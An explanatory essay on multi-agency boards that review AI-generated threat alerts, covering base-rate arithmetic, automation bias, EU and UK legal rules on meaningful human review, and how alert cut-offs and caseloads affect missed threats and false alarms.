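# Human Review of AI-Generated Threat Alerts by a Multi-Agency Board

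## What the board sees and what it never sees

Human review of AI-generated threat alerts is a way to find rare dangers in very large collections of data. Software scans messages, travel bookings, camera feeds or case files for signs of an attack or a serious crime, and people decide which of its warnings justify action, such as closing an account, searching someone at the airport or making an arrest. Sometimes one agency holds the travel data, another the criminal records and a third the power to detain, so a board drawn from those agencies has to decide together. Such boards make sense because nobody can read ten million records and few people want a program to order an arrest by itself. But the board is in an odd position because it reads only the cases selected by the software it oversees.

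The system first scores every record with a statistical model or against rules that analysts have written. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) describes one rule that picks out air passengers who fly a route popular with drug traffickers on a last-minute ticket paid for in cash. A record that scores high enough becomes an alert, a case the system marks as a possible threat. A busy system produces more alerts than a board can discuss, so only those above a cut-off score or rank are passed on. Staff may screen these alerts before the board sees them. Education Week (2025) reported that at VOLT, a company whose software scans school camera feeds, a trained employee watches a few seconds of video on either side of the flagged moment and decides whether to alert the school or the authorities. The board confirms or rejects each remaining case.

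People already review automated alerts in quite different fields. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag ChatGPT conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Passenger Information Units across the European Union check airline bookings against watch lists and rules, and staff must review each match before passing it to the police or another authority. According to a joint statement that the East County Times printed in *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, software in Baltimore County, Maryland, scans footage from more than 7,000 school cameras for guns, and school safety staff validate or cancel each alert; a police official joined them in reviewing one at Kenwood High School.

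Only some of these reviews involve several agencies. OpenAI's reviewers report to the company, while most EU countries have lent their passenger units staff from police, customs and other authorities that act on the matches.

### Four outcomes and a worked example

A record either concerns a real threat or does not, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) lists them for airport security as hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection. For threat alerts, a hit is a real threat that the system flags, and a correct rejection is a harmless record that it does not flag. A false alert is an alert about someone or something that is no threat. A missed threat is a real threat that never reaches the board, usually because the system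 did not flag it. A threat that the system flags but leaves below the cut-off also counts as missed.

No threshold eliminates both missed threats and false alarms. Sterchi and colleagues explain that harmless and dangerous bags each produce a range of suspicion in a screener, and the two ranges overlap. A screener who becomes more willing to call a bag dangerous will catch more weapons but also stop more harmless luggage. One who called every bag dangerous would have a perfect hit rate but would stop every passenger. Whoever sets the threshold of a scoring system faces the same trade-off.

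A hypothetical system screens 10,000,000 records a year, of which 100 concern real threats. It raises 10,080 alerts, 80 of them for real threats, and sends the 500 highest-ranked alerts to the board.

| Where the record ends up | Records | Real threats | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and sent to the board | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| Flagged, not sent | 9,580 | 20 | 9,560 |
| Not flagged | 9,989,920 | 20 | 9,989,900 |
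| Total | 10,000,000 | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The base rate is the share of all screened records that are real threats, here one in 100,000. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats, here 80 out of 10,080, or about 0.8%. Among the board's 500 cases, that share rises to 12% because the ranking has moved the likelier cases to the top. Anyone who buys or audits such a system should ask which stage a quoted figure applies to, because a supplier could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 80% for a system that puts only 60% of real threats in front of the board.

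It may seem strange that a system can find four threats in five and still be wrong about 99 alerts in every 100. The cause is the sheer number of harmless records. This system flags only 0.1% of them by mistake, but 0.1% of almost ten million is 10,000. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the system flags. With the numbers above, that comes to 0.000008 ÷ (0.000008 + 0.001), or roughly 0.008. When threats are this rare, the false alarm rate swamps everything else in the formula. Raising sensitivity from 80% to a perfect 100% would lift precision only from 0.8% to 1%.

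Critics of mass screening rely heavily on this arithmetic. *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019), which the Austrian digital rights group Epicenter.works wrote for the European campaign network EDRi, gives the example of a city of a million people with 100 terrorists and a detector that is wrong 1% of the time. The detector flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 innocent people. The article also reports real figures from Austria, whose passenger unit had received 7,633,867 records by mid-May 2019. The software produced about 490 hits a day, and the whole period yielded 51 confirmed matches, which are not yet proof of a crime. That is one confirmed match for every 700 to 1,000 hits, depending on when the count starts.

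EDRi concludes that such a system secures neither safety nor privacy. Its arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the flagged people are harmed. If a careful second review clears nearly all of them before any agency acts against them, low precision mainly wastes staff time, though they also lose some privacy because a stranger has read their files. The best argument for having a board is that it can provide this second review.

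### What review corrects and what it cannot reach

Suppose the board is good at its work, confirming 90% of the real threats it sees and rejecting 80% of the false alerts. If the agencies acted on every case above the cut-off, they would act on 60 real threats and 440 false alerts. With the board, they would act on 54 real threats and 88 false alerts, reducing wrongful actions by four fifths.

The board prevents 352 wrongful actions but also rejects six real threats, which is about 59 wrongful actions prevented for each threat rejected. Review is therefore worth having unless letting a threat go does more than 59 times the harm of acting against someone harmless. It could do that much more harm when the action is a polite phone call and the threat is a bomb, and then a far more lenient board, or even automatic approval, could be the better policy. The case for strict review is much stronger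 when the action is an armed arrest.

The board never sees the other 40 threats. Twenty are among the 9,580 alerts that the system did not send to it, and twenty are among the nearly ten million records that the system did not flag. Even a board that confirmed every real threat and rejected every false alert would act on only the 60 real threats it receives. With the board confirming 90% of the real threats it sees, the system and the board together act on 54% of all threats (0.60 × 0.90). Better judgement by the board can raise the 0.90 but not the 0.60, which depends on the scoring and the cut-off.

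The board also cannot tell from its own cases how many real threats it never sees. Suppose the ten million records held 1,000 real threats instead of 100, and the system flagged none of the extra 900. Sensitivity would drop from 80% to 8%, but the board would receive the same 500 cases, confirm the same 54 threats and write the same annual report. People can estimate precision, at least roughly, by following up the alerts they have, but to estimate sensitivity they have to look at records the system did not flag.

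Published figures tend to cover only the cases that reviewers see. The European Commission reports that in 2019 automated processing flagged 0.59% of the air passengers whose data national units had collected, and that the units passed 0.11% on to the authorities after review. Reviewers therefore dropped about four in five matches. They may have been right nearly every time, but the two percentages don't show whether they were. The Commission's document lists as a safeguard that when passengers match nothing, "their data are not further accessed". This protects their privacy, but it also means that no one looks for missed threats among them during the routine check. Investigators can still request stored data later if a name comes up in a particular case.

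The same limit applies to technical improvements. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, so that reviewers can start with the most likely cases. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in the company's early tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the existing system, so its flags were about twice as likely to be right. This is a large gain for reviewers and spares them much distressing work. But the tests compared the classifier with the older system, so they don't count abusive images that both systems missed.

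Counts of actions taken are even less informative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Those referrals might cover nearly all the dangerous users or a small fraction of them.

Missed threats can come to light from outside, after the harm. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting. The company's safety team had earlier flagged the shooter for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI did not tell the police because the conversations fell below the company's own threshold for referral, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*.

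### Automation bias

The board's 80% rejection rate for false alerts in the calculation above is an assumption, and it may be too high. People who work with a machine that is usually right may follow it instead of checking the evidence themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the result, but even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm itself is not working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". A board that fills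 in a form for each case can fail in the same way.

Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it and so "has been given an impossible task". This is too pessimistic about a threat board's ability to catch false alerts. Bainbridge's operator has to keep up with the computer in real time, but a board may have hours or days, and its members can bring files that the software never had. A police officer, for example, may know that the suspicious traveller is a courier for a hospital. The objection is stronger against the claim that a board can vouch for the system as a whole, because no member can rescore ten million records to check whether the system flagged the right 500.

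The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. It appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996). *Automation Bias*, a later study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in computerised cockpits, traced such errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has since applied the idea to AI in national security and military operations.

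In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that follow from automation bias. A commission error is acting on the system's advice when the advice is wrong. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert.

American forces came close to a commission error in 2026. According to a CNN story quoted in Shostack's *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (2026), just before a planned operation against a Chinese ship, officials looked harder at the intelligence report behind it. They found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They could catch the error, even that late, because they had the faulty report.

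A board has no such chance to catch an omission error. In Skitka's simulated flights, students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the automated aid, so those who kept checking the gauges could catch an event the aid had failed to report. Pilots also have instruments, so it makes sense to train them to keep checking. A board member sees only the 500 cases. Even the most vigilant member cannot spot a threat in a record that nobody has opened, so the remedy has to start with people reading some of the records the system left out.

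## What makes human review meaningful

Several laws treat an automated decision about someone differently when a person takes a meaningful part in it. Meaningful participation is hard to verify because a signature could follow an hour's reading or none. An inspector can identify a board that falls short by checking whether its reviewers have five things: evidence beyond the system's score, enough time, competence, authority to refuse, and some view of what the system filtered out.

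### Five conditions an inspector can check

Reviewers can improve on the software's ranking only when they know something the score leaves out, such as the rest of a conversation or a file from another agency. Suppose the members of the hypothetical board knew only that each of their 500 cases had scored above the cut-off. About 12% of the cases are real threats, but the members would have no reason to confirm one and reject another. If they also saw the exact scores, they could reject the lowest, but that would be a second, higher cut-off, which the software could apply without them. To check whether the board did more than repeat the score, an inspector can take a few dozen confirmed cases and ask which other fact persuaded the board in each.

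Board members need time to read the evidence before anyone acts on an alert. A log of when each member opened the file and when they voted is enough to show whether they could have read it. A member who votes ninety seconds after opening a forty-page file has not reviewed it. Reviewing an arrest the next morning also helps little, because the board can get the person released but can't undo the arrest.

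To review alerts competently, board members have to know what the system can detect and how often it is wrong. Knowing how to build such a system matters little. A member who knows that 88 of every 100 cases before the board are harmless will look harder for an innocent explanation, whereas one who assumes that most alerts are right may mistake it for a cover story. An inspector can ask each member what share of past alerts turned out to be real and which kinds of threat the system was never built to find.

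A board has the authority to refuse if its refusal stops the action. It lacks that authority if it may only comment, if refusals, but not confirmations, need a senior officer's approval, or if an agency can still act under its own powers after a refusal. The best check is to trace some past refusals and see whether anyone acted anyway. Having no refusals to trace is also a warning sign, at least for a board like the hypothetical one, where 440 of the 500 cases are harmless.

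The last condition is that members regularly receive information about the records the system filtered out, such as how many real threats other staff found in a random sample. Members don't have to read those records themselves, but they can't get this information from the board's own cases. An evaluator can test for this condition by asking members roughly how many threats the system missed last year and what they base their estimate on.

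Reviewers' evidence, time, competence and authority mainly protect the people the system flags. Their access to the records it filtered out mainly protects people whom a missed threat would harm, and the law gives those people much less protection.

### The passenger rules and the 2022 judgment

The most detailed legal rules on reviewing threat alerts come from air travel. Airlines send each EU country's Passenger Information Unit their passenger name records (PNR), which hold booking details such as itinerary, payment and baggage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, requires staff to review each match individually.

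The rule is stricter than the hypothetical system, in which the board never receives the 9,580 alerts below the cut-off. If those alerts were positive matches under the directive, staff would have to review all 10,080. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,680 hours, or about one full-time job, and it would give someone a chance to find the 20 real threats among the 9,580. But the unit could also comply by tightening its matching rules until the 9,580 no longer counted as matches. The 20 threats would then be among the unflagged records, which the directive doesn't require anyone to review.

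The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian non-profit, challenged Belgium's version of this law in 2017. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, but read strict limits into it. The ruling relies heavily on human review. Automated matching uses unverified booking data and makes many mistakes, so the system's fitness for its purpose "depends essentially on the proper functioning of the verification" by staff, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

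The Court therefore required member states to give reviewers objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns a person who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated matching discriminates. If the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. The unit must also keep records of its reviews and have enough staff and resources to do them. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities that act on the match must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's result, which comes close to a legal definition of authority to refuse. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) adds that a police officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough to establish the required link between a crime and air travel.

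The Court also barred units from using self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that such a system could make individual review pointless, because it might be impossible to work out why the program had produced a match. Passengers would then struggle to challenge the result in court. Reviewers need the reason for a match to know what to check. If a passenger matched because of a last-minute cash ticket, for example, a reviewer can look for an ordinary reason to buy one.

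Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, points out that the ban covers only systems that rewrite their criteria without human involvement or are too opaque to challenge. A model that people retrain and approve at intervals, and that gives usable reasons, might be lawful.

The judgment also gives passengers a way to seek redress. They must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. If a passenger sues, both the court and the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, although the passenger's access can be limited where State security is under threat. A board could learn from such lawsuits about false alerts that it confirmed. It will rarely learn about missed threats this way, because a passenger whom the system failed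 to flag has no reason to sue.

Critics of the judgment accept the need for review but doubt that the Court explained how to do it. Thönnes, who had earlier worked on a similar case against the directive, found no objective review criteria in the ruling. According to *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (Haitsma, 2023), the Court didn't deal with automation bias either. A unit therefore has to write its own criteria. For example, it could let staff pass on a match to the cash-ticket rule only after they have confirmed the passenger's identity and found at least one suspicious fact that doesn't come from the booking.

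Thönnes goes further and doubts that any review criteria could make up for so many false matches. In the hypothetical system, a reviewer who confirms 90% of real threats and rejects 80% of false alerts would, given all 10,080 alerts, pass on 72 real threats and 2,000 harmless people, so more than 96% of the confirmed cases would be wrong. For half of them to be right, the reviewer would have to reject about 99.3% of the false alerts. That might be easy when most matches are simple confusions of names, which a reviewer can resolve by checking a date of birth. It is much harder when the match rests on a pattern of behaviour that many innocent people share. The objection is therefore stronger against some kinds of matching than others, and a unit can find out how far it applies by measuring its reviewers' performance on each kind.

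Compliance has also been slow. In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board was still calling on national legislatures to amend their PNR laws as soon as possible.

### The AI Act and awareness of bias

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes many uses in policing and border control, but it doesn't obviously include a company's scanning of its own users' chats for threats.

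Article 14 also names automation bias, and providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find it weak, partly because the duty falls on the provider, while the bias affects the deployer's staff and its causes include workload, motivation and how the organisation runs, which the provider doesn't control. The Act also requires only awareness, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still give in to it after a long shift.

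Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that bias distorted a decision, a regulator needs some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many real cases nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. That would help in designing screens and training. A threat board can also avoid part of the problem of proof by using seeded cases, which are made up and have a known right answer, so a wrong confirmation shows up as an error.

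For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, Article 14 adds a two-person rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They may come from different organisations, so two members of a multi-agency board could do it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Most threat boards would use such a system in those fields, so a board should find out whether its own country has made that exception before relying on the second check.

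None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A police force that buys a threat-scoring system now could use it for a year before Article 14 takes effect.

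### When the score is already the decision

A board can have every formal power and still follow the score out of habit. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA refused to give details and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

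That argument mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court rejected it, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender can't give one and the agency doesn't have to. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

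The same reasoning could apply to any board that confirms almost every alert. If members approve 498 of 500 alerts and can't say why, a flagged person could argue that the software made the decision and the board's vote was a formality. But the ruling sets no percentage, and a high approval rate alone proves little, since a very accurate system would produce one too. The ruling also interprets the GDPR, which applies to companies but not to police work against crime. That work falls under the separate Law Enforcement Directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions. The Court's reasoning may well apply there too, but *SCHUFA* did not decide whether it does.

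In the UK, a 2025 reform of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since February 2026, treats a police decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but a minister can make regulations on which cases qualify.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail in draft guidance. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) covers the general data protection rules, which use the same phrase. It calls for a reviewer who can influence the outcome, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes account of the data behind the decision. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions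 that nobody checks remain fully automated, so a board that read every tenth alert and approved the rest unread would not meet the standard. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to finalise the guidance in summer 2026 and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027.

The Act gives people the right to learn about a significant decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention, but only if the decision was solely automated. Once a police force can call its board's involvement meaningful under the UK test, those particular rights no longer apply. Flagged people then depend more on the quality of the board's work, and the force has a reason to describe that work generously. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

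### National security, and the records nobody has to read

The table compares the four sets of rules with the five conditions. "Indirectly" means that a rule doesn't state the condition but would be hard to satisfy without it.

| | PNR Directive and C-817/19 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | UK test and draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the score | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes, in the guidance |
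| Time | Indirectly, through staff and resources | Indirectly, through support | No | Review must come first, in the guidance |
| Competence | Indirectly, through rules for reviewers | Yes | No | Yes, in the guidance |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes, in the guidance |
| View of what was filtered out | No | No | No | No |

National security weakens these protections to different degrees. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a multi-agency board's system should stay within the Act if it serves both an intelligence service and the ordinary police. The GDPR doesn't cover national security activities. The PNR judgment has no such general exemption for passenger units, whose purpose includes fighting terrorism. However, authorities can withhold the evidence on State security grounds from the passenger, though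 not from the court.

The UK exemption allows a police force to act on an alert first and consult the board later. The force may withhold the rights to information and challenge when it needs to do so for national security, public security or the prevention of crime, but it must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. In the hypothetical case, all 440 harmless people above the cut-off could face a search or an arrest before any board member had opened their files. The UK's intelligence services come under a separate part of the Act, so members of the same board may work under different rules.

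No set of rules in the table requires anyone to read records that the system did not flag. This is because data protection law covers decisions that affect a person, and leaving a record unflagged does not affect the person it concerns. The future victim of a missed threat usually does not appear in the record.

Two provisions come close to requiring a search for missed threats. The AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are and to monitor them after sale, which could reveal missed threats if the provider chooses to measure them. The PNR judgment requires units to check that their matching doesn't discriminate, which they can't do from the matches alone. If 60% of flagged passengers belong to one group, the unit also needs to know whether that group makes up 60% of all passengers or 6%. But this check needs only totals for the unflagged passengers, so it doesn't require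 anyone to read their records and look for threats.

Passenger law makes it harder in some respects to review a discard sample, a random selection of cases the system did not send up. The judgment requires units to use their experience to reduce false positives as far as possible, but it has no matching instruction about missed threats. It also forbids them to keep a passenger's data beyond six months unless objective evidence suggests a risk. If a plot comes to light a year later, the unit may no longer be able to check whether its system missed the plotters. Other agencies can obtain a passenger's stored data after the flight only on new, objective evidence, which a random sample lacks. The unit's own analysts may have more freedom, since the directive lets them analyse records to improve their criteria. These limits protect millions of innocent travellers, but because of them, a board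 that wants a discard sample should settle its legal basis before the system starts running.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these rules assume that people can provide effective oversight once they have the means. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require meaningful human input. Green then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies give them.

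Green argues that a rule like this does harm beyond failing to work. Adding a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can keep a system it might otherwise have had to abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it. The UK test shows how this could happen, because a force that adds a board is freed from some of the duties it owes to the people flagged.

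Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. If the system violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, however many reviewers it added. The agency would then have to publish its justification and wait for democratic review and approval.

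Green's evidence concerns people in general who work with algorithms, often a single judge or caseworker with a risk score and little time. A threat board with several agencies' files and a week to read them might do better or worse, and nobody can tell which from the rules that set it up. Suppose two boards have the same powers, training certificates and signed forms, but one rejects 80% of the false alerts it sees and the other rejects 10%. With the hypothetical caseload, the first leaves 88 harmless people facing action and the second leaves 396.

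That difference of 308 people is also the best reply to Green. If a trial shows that a board rejects four out of five false alerts while confirming nearly all the real threats, abolishing it because other reviewers perform badly would expose hundreds of harmless people to searches or arrests. Green's proposal would allow such a board, since it permits oversight that evidence supports. The remaining dispute is over what an agency should do before there is evidence. Most current rules let it start once it has appointed reviewers, whereas Green would make it wait. Waiting seems right when the action is an arrest and testing the board on old cases would take a few months. It is harder to defend when a threat is urgent and the action is a phone call.

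Public approval is the harder part for security agencies, because people could use a published description of the criteria to avoid being flagged. The PNR judgment suggests giving the public a general explanation and a court the full criteria. An agency could likewise publish its board's error rates and let an independent body with security clearance examine the rest.

Green would also require the agency to show that the algorithm improves on the decisions people make without it. In threat detection, fewer false alerts aren't enough to show this, because a system that flagged nobody would have none. The agency would also have to estimate how many threats the new system and the old method each miss.

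## Setting the cut-off and the board's caseload

The hypothetical board reads 500 cases a year because someone set the cut-off at rank 500. The software would run just as well with a cut-off at rank 100, or with none. The cut-off determines how many innocent people's files the board reads and how many threats the agencies drop without human review, so choosing it is a policy decision, even when an engineer does it in the software's settings.

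### What each cut-off costs

The table shows four possible cut-offs for the same system. The rows for 100 and 2,000 cases depend on further assumptions about how well the software ranks its alerts.

| Cases sent to the board | Real threats | Harmless | Flagged threats not sent | Extra cases per extra threat |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 55 | 4 |
| 500 | 60 | 440 | 20 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 72 | 1,928 | 8 | 125 |
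| 10,080 | 80 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,010 |

Expanding the board's review from 500 cases to all 10,080 would bring it 20 more real threats and 9,560 more harmless people. The further down the ranking the board goes, the more harmless people it reviews for each additional real threat, because the likeliest cases are at the top.

The lower steps take so much review work because threats are rare, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. For half the alerts to be real at the same sensitivity, the system could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 125,000, instead of one in 1,000. The cut-off at 500 gets closer to that rate but misses some threats. It flags 60% of threats and only 0.0044% of harmless records.

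Statistics can't settle whether 20 more threats are worth 9,560 more harmless people. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security, points out that a missed attack and a needless investigation have unequal costs. A simple rule follows: review a case if

chance that it is real > cost of a review ÷ harm that catching a real threat prevents.

Each review takes staff time and reduces someone's privacy. In the bottom 8,080 cases, one in 1,010 is real, so reviewing them makes sense only if the benefit of catching one threat outweighs the burden of 1,010 reviews. It probably does for a bomb plot, but probably not for a plan to smuggle cigarettes. The rule also assumes that the board catches every real threat it reads, however many cases it has.

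### Who should choose it

The vendor knows best how the scores behave, because it has tested the software and may have seen it run for other customers. But it doesn't know how rare threats are in this agency's records or what a false alert leads to there. Its commercial interest could also favor a low cut-off, which protects it from blame for a missed threat, or a high one, which makes the software's precision look better.

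Board members know which alerts wasted their time and how many they can read properly. However, they see false alerts every week and never see the threats that fall below the cut-off, so they are likely to want the cut-off set too high.

The operating agency is the natural choice to set the cut-off because it has to answer for the result and can hire more staff. However, it may set the cut-off to suit its workload. *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (Saunders, 2023), the report of a public inquiry into a suicide bombing, describes how MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, dealt with people returning from Libya in 2017. Many had legitimate reasons to go there, so MI5 investigated only those who met particular indicators. One officer found this "slightly uncomfortable", while a senior colleague found it a "relief" to have a clear policy. Saunders accepted that MI5 needed some threshold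 but judged this one too high, and thought pressure on resources had probably influenced it.

More data can lead an agency to raise its threshold. After the attacks of 2017, MI5 planned to monitor the travel of many more people whose cases it had closed. It told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that the change would mean "raising our bar somewhat" for what got deeper attention, according to the committee's report, *The 2017 Attacks* (2018). That may be a sensible way to use limited staff, but a new source of alerts can make alerts from existing sources less likely to reach a person.

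The agency should therefore set the cut-off in writing, using the vendor's figures and the board's experience, and state whether cost or capacity decided it. If it chose 500 instead of 2,000 only because the board lacked time, whoever controls the budget should know that the board will not see an estimated 12 threats a year as a result. Companies that scan their own users' messages have nobody else to ask where to set the cut-off, so OpenAI chose its own threshold for telling the police.

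Someone also has to decide whether the cut-off is a rank or a score. Suppose a change in travel habits doubles the number of harmless records with high scores. A cut-off at rank 500 keeps the board's workload steady, but harmless cases push some real threats off the list. A fixed score keeps all 60 threats on the list, but the caseload rises from 500 to 940. An agency could use a fixed score but cap the number of cases, and report each month how many cases the cap excluded.

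### Eighteen minutes or fifty-four seconds

A board that holds 50 three-hour meetings a year has 9,000 minutes a year for cases. With 500 cases, it can spend 18 minutes on each, including the presentation, the questions and the vote. With 2,000 it has four and a half minutes for each, and with all 10,080 alerts about 54 seconds. Giving every alert 18 minutes would take 3,024 hours a year, which would require roughly twenty such boards.

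If the board's hours are fixed, a lower cut-off could reduce the number of threats it catches. At 500 cases, the board confirms 90% of the 60 real threats, or 54. At 10,080 cases, there would be 80 real threats, but the board would catch fewer than 54 if it confirmed less than 67.5% of them. The lower cut-off would also do more harm to innocent people. If the board still rejected 80% of false alerts, it would confirm 2,000 of them instead of 88, and if it rejected only 40%, it would confirm 6,000. Nobody knows exactly how much worse a board's judgement would be at 54 seconds a case, but its members could not open a second agency's file in that time.

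Boards can make better use of the hours they have. If 300 of the 500 cases are easy and take five minutes each, the other 200 can have over 37 minutes each. But someone has to pick out the easy ones, and if that person relies on the score, the score in effect becomes a second cut-off. Members can also read the files in advance. Half an hour of reading per case would take each member 250 hours a year, or almost seven working weeks, which a senior police officer is unlikely to have.

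UK pilots suggest that even a small caseload can be hard work. In *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take*, Anderson (2019) reviewed pilots in which MI5 and counter-terrorism police shared cases with local authorities and other agencies. The cases were people whom MI5 had just stopped investigating but still considered high risk. Only 10–20% showed enough change in behaviour to suggest that they needed an intervention or a fresh look from investigators, which surprised staff. Staff struggled to run the pilots at scale and at speed, partly because they had trouble getting clearance to share information and needed training to write the assessments.

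### Alert overload

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intruders, have the most experience of too many alerts. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), which draws on earlier studies, a typical company's centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, of which more than 51% are false, or 60–80% in some studies. If each alert took ten minutes to review, 17,000 a week would keep about 70 analysts busy full time.

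Analysts who can't keep up with alerts start to miss some. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes alert fatigue as a mixture of high volume, frequent false alarms and time pressure that makes analysts less attentive and less consistent. *REFINE* (2026), which proposes a system for sorting alerts, cites research finding that overload directly lowers the quality of triage, the first sorting of alerts by urgency. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the American retailer Target, which suffered a major breach because its security software's warnings were lost among so many other alerts.

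This research doesn't give a safe caseload for a threat board. Analysts sit at a screen for whole shifts, while board members meet for a few hours and can question each other. But 88% of the board's cases are false alerts, a higher share than in most of the research's estimates. The board can look for its own limit by comparing its error rates early and late in long meetings.

AI can reduce the board's workload in several ways. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications and divides the work into filtering, triage, correlation and the use of generative AI. Correlation, which groups related alerts, is the safest of these for a board because it needn't drop anyone. If the 500 cases concerned only 400 people, merging the duplicates would raise the time per person from 18 minutes to 22.5.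 Generative tools can also help people read alerts faster without moving the cut-off. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited in *REFINE*, found that analysts mostly used language models to understand alerts and seldom to decide what to do about them.

Filtering is riskier because it adds another cut-off. *CORTEX* describes a 2025 system called AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions, closes harmless alerts automatically and passes on critical ones. Its developers reported a much lighter workload and few missed threats. These results are promising, but a program that imitates analysts may also learn their mistakes. If analysts always closed a certain kind of real threat, the program would too, and a test that used their decisions as the right answers would count those closures as correct.

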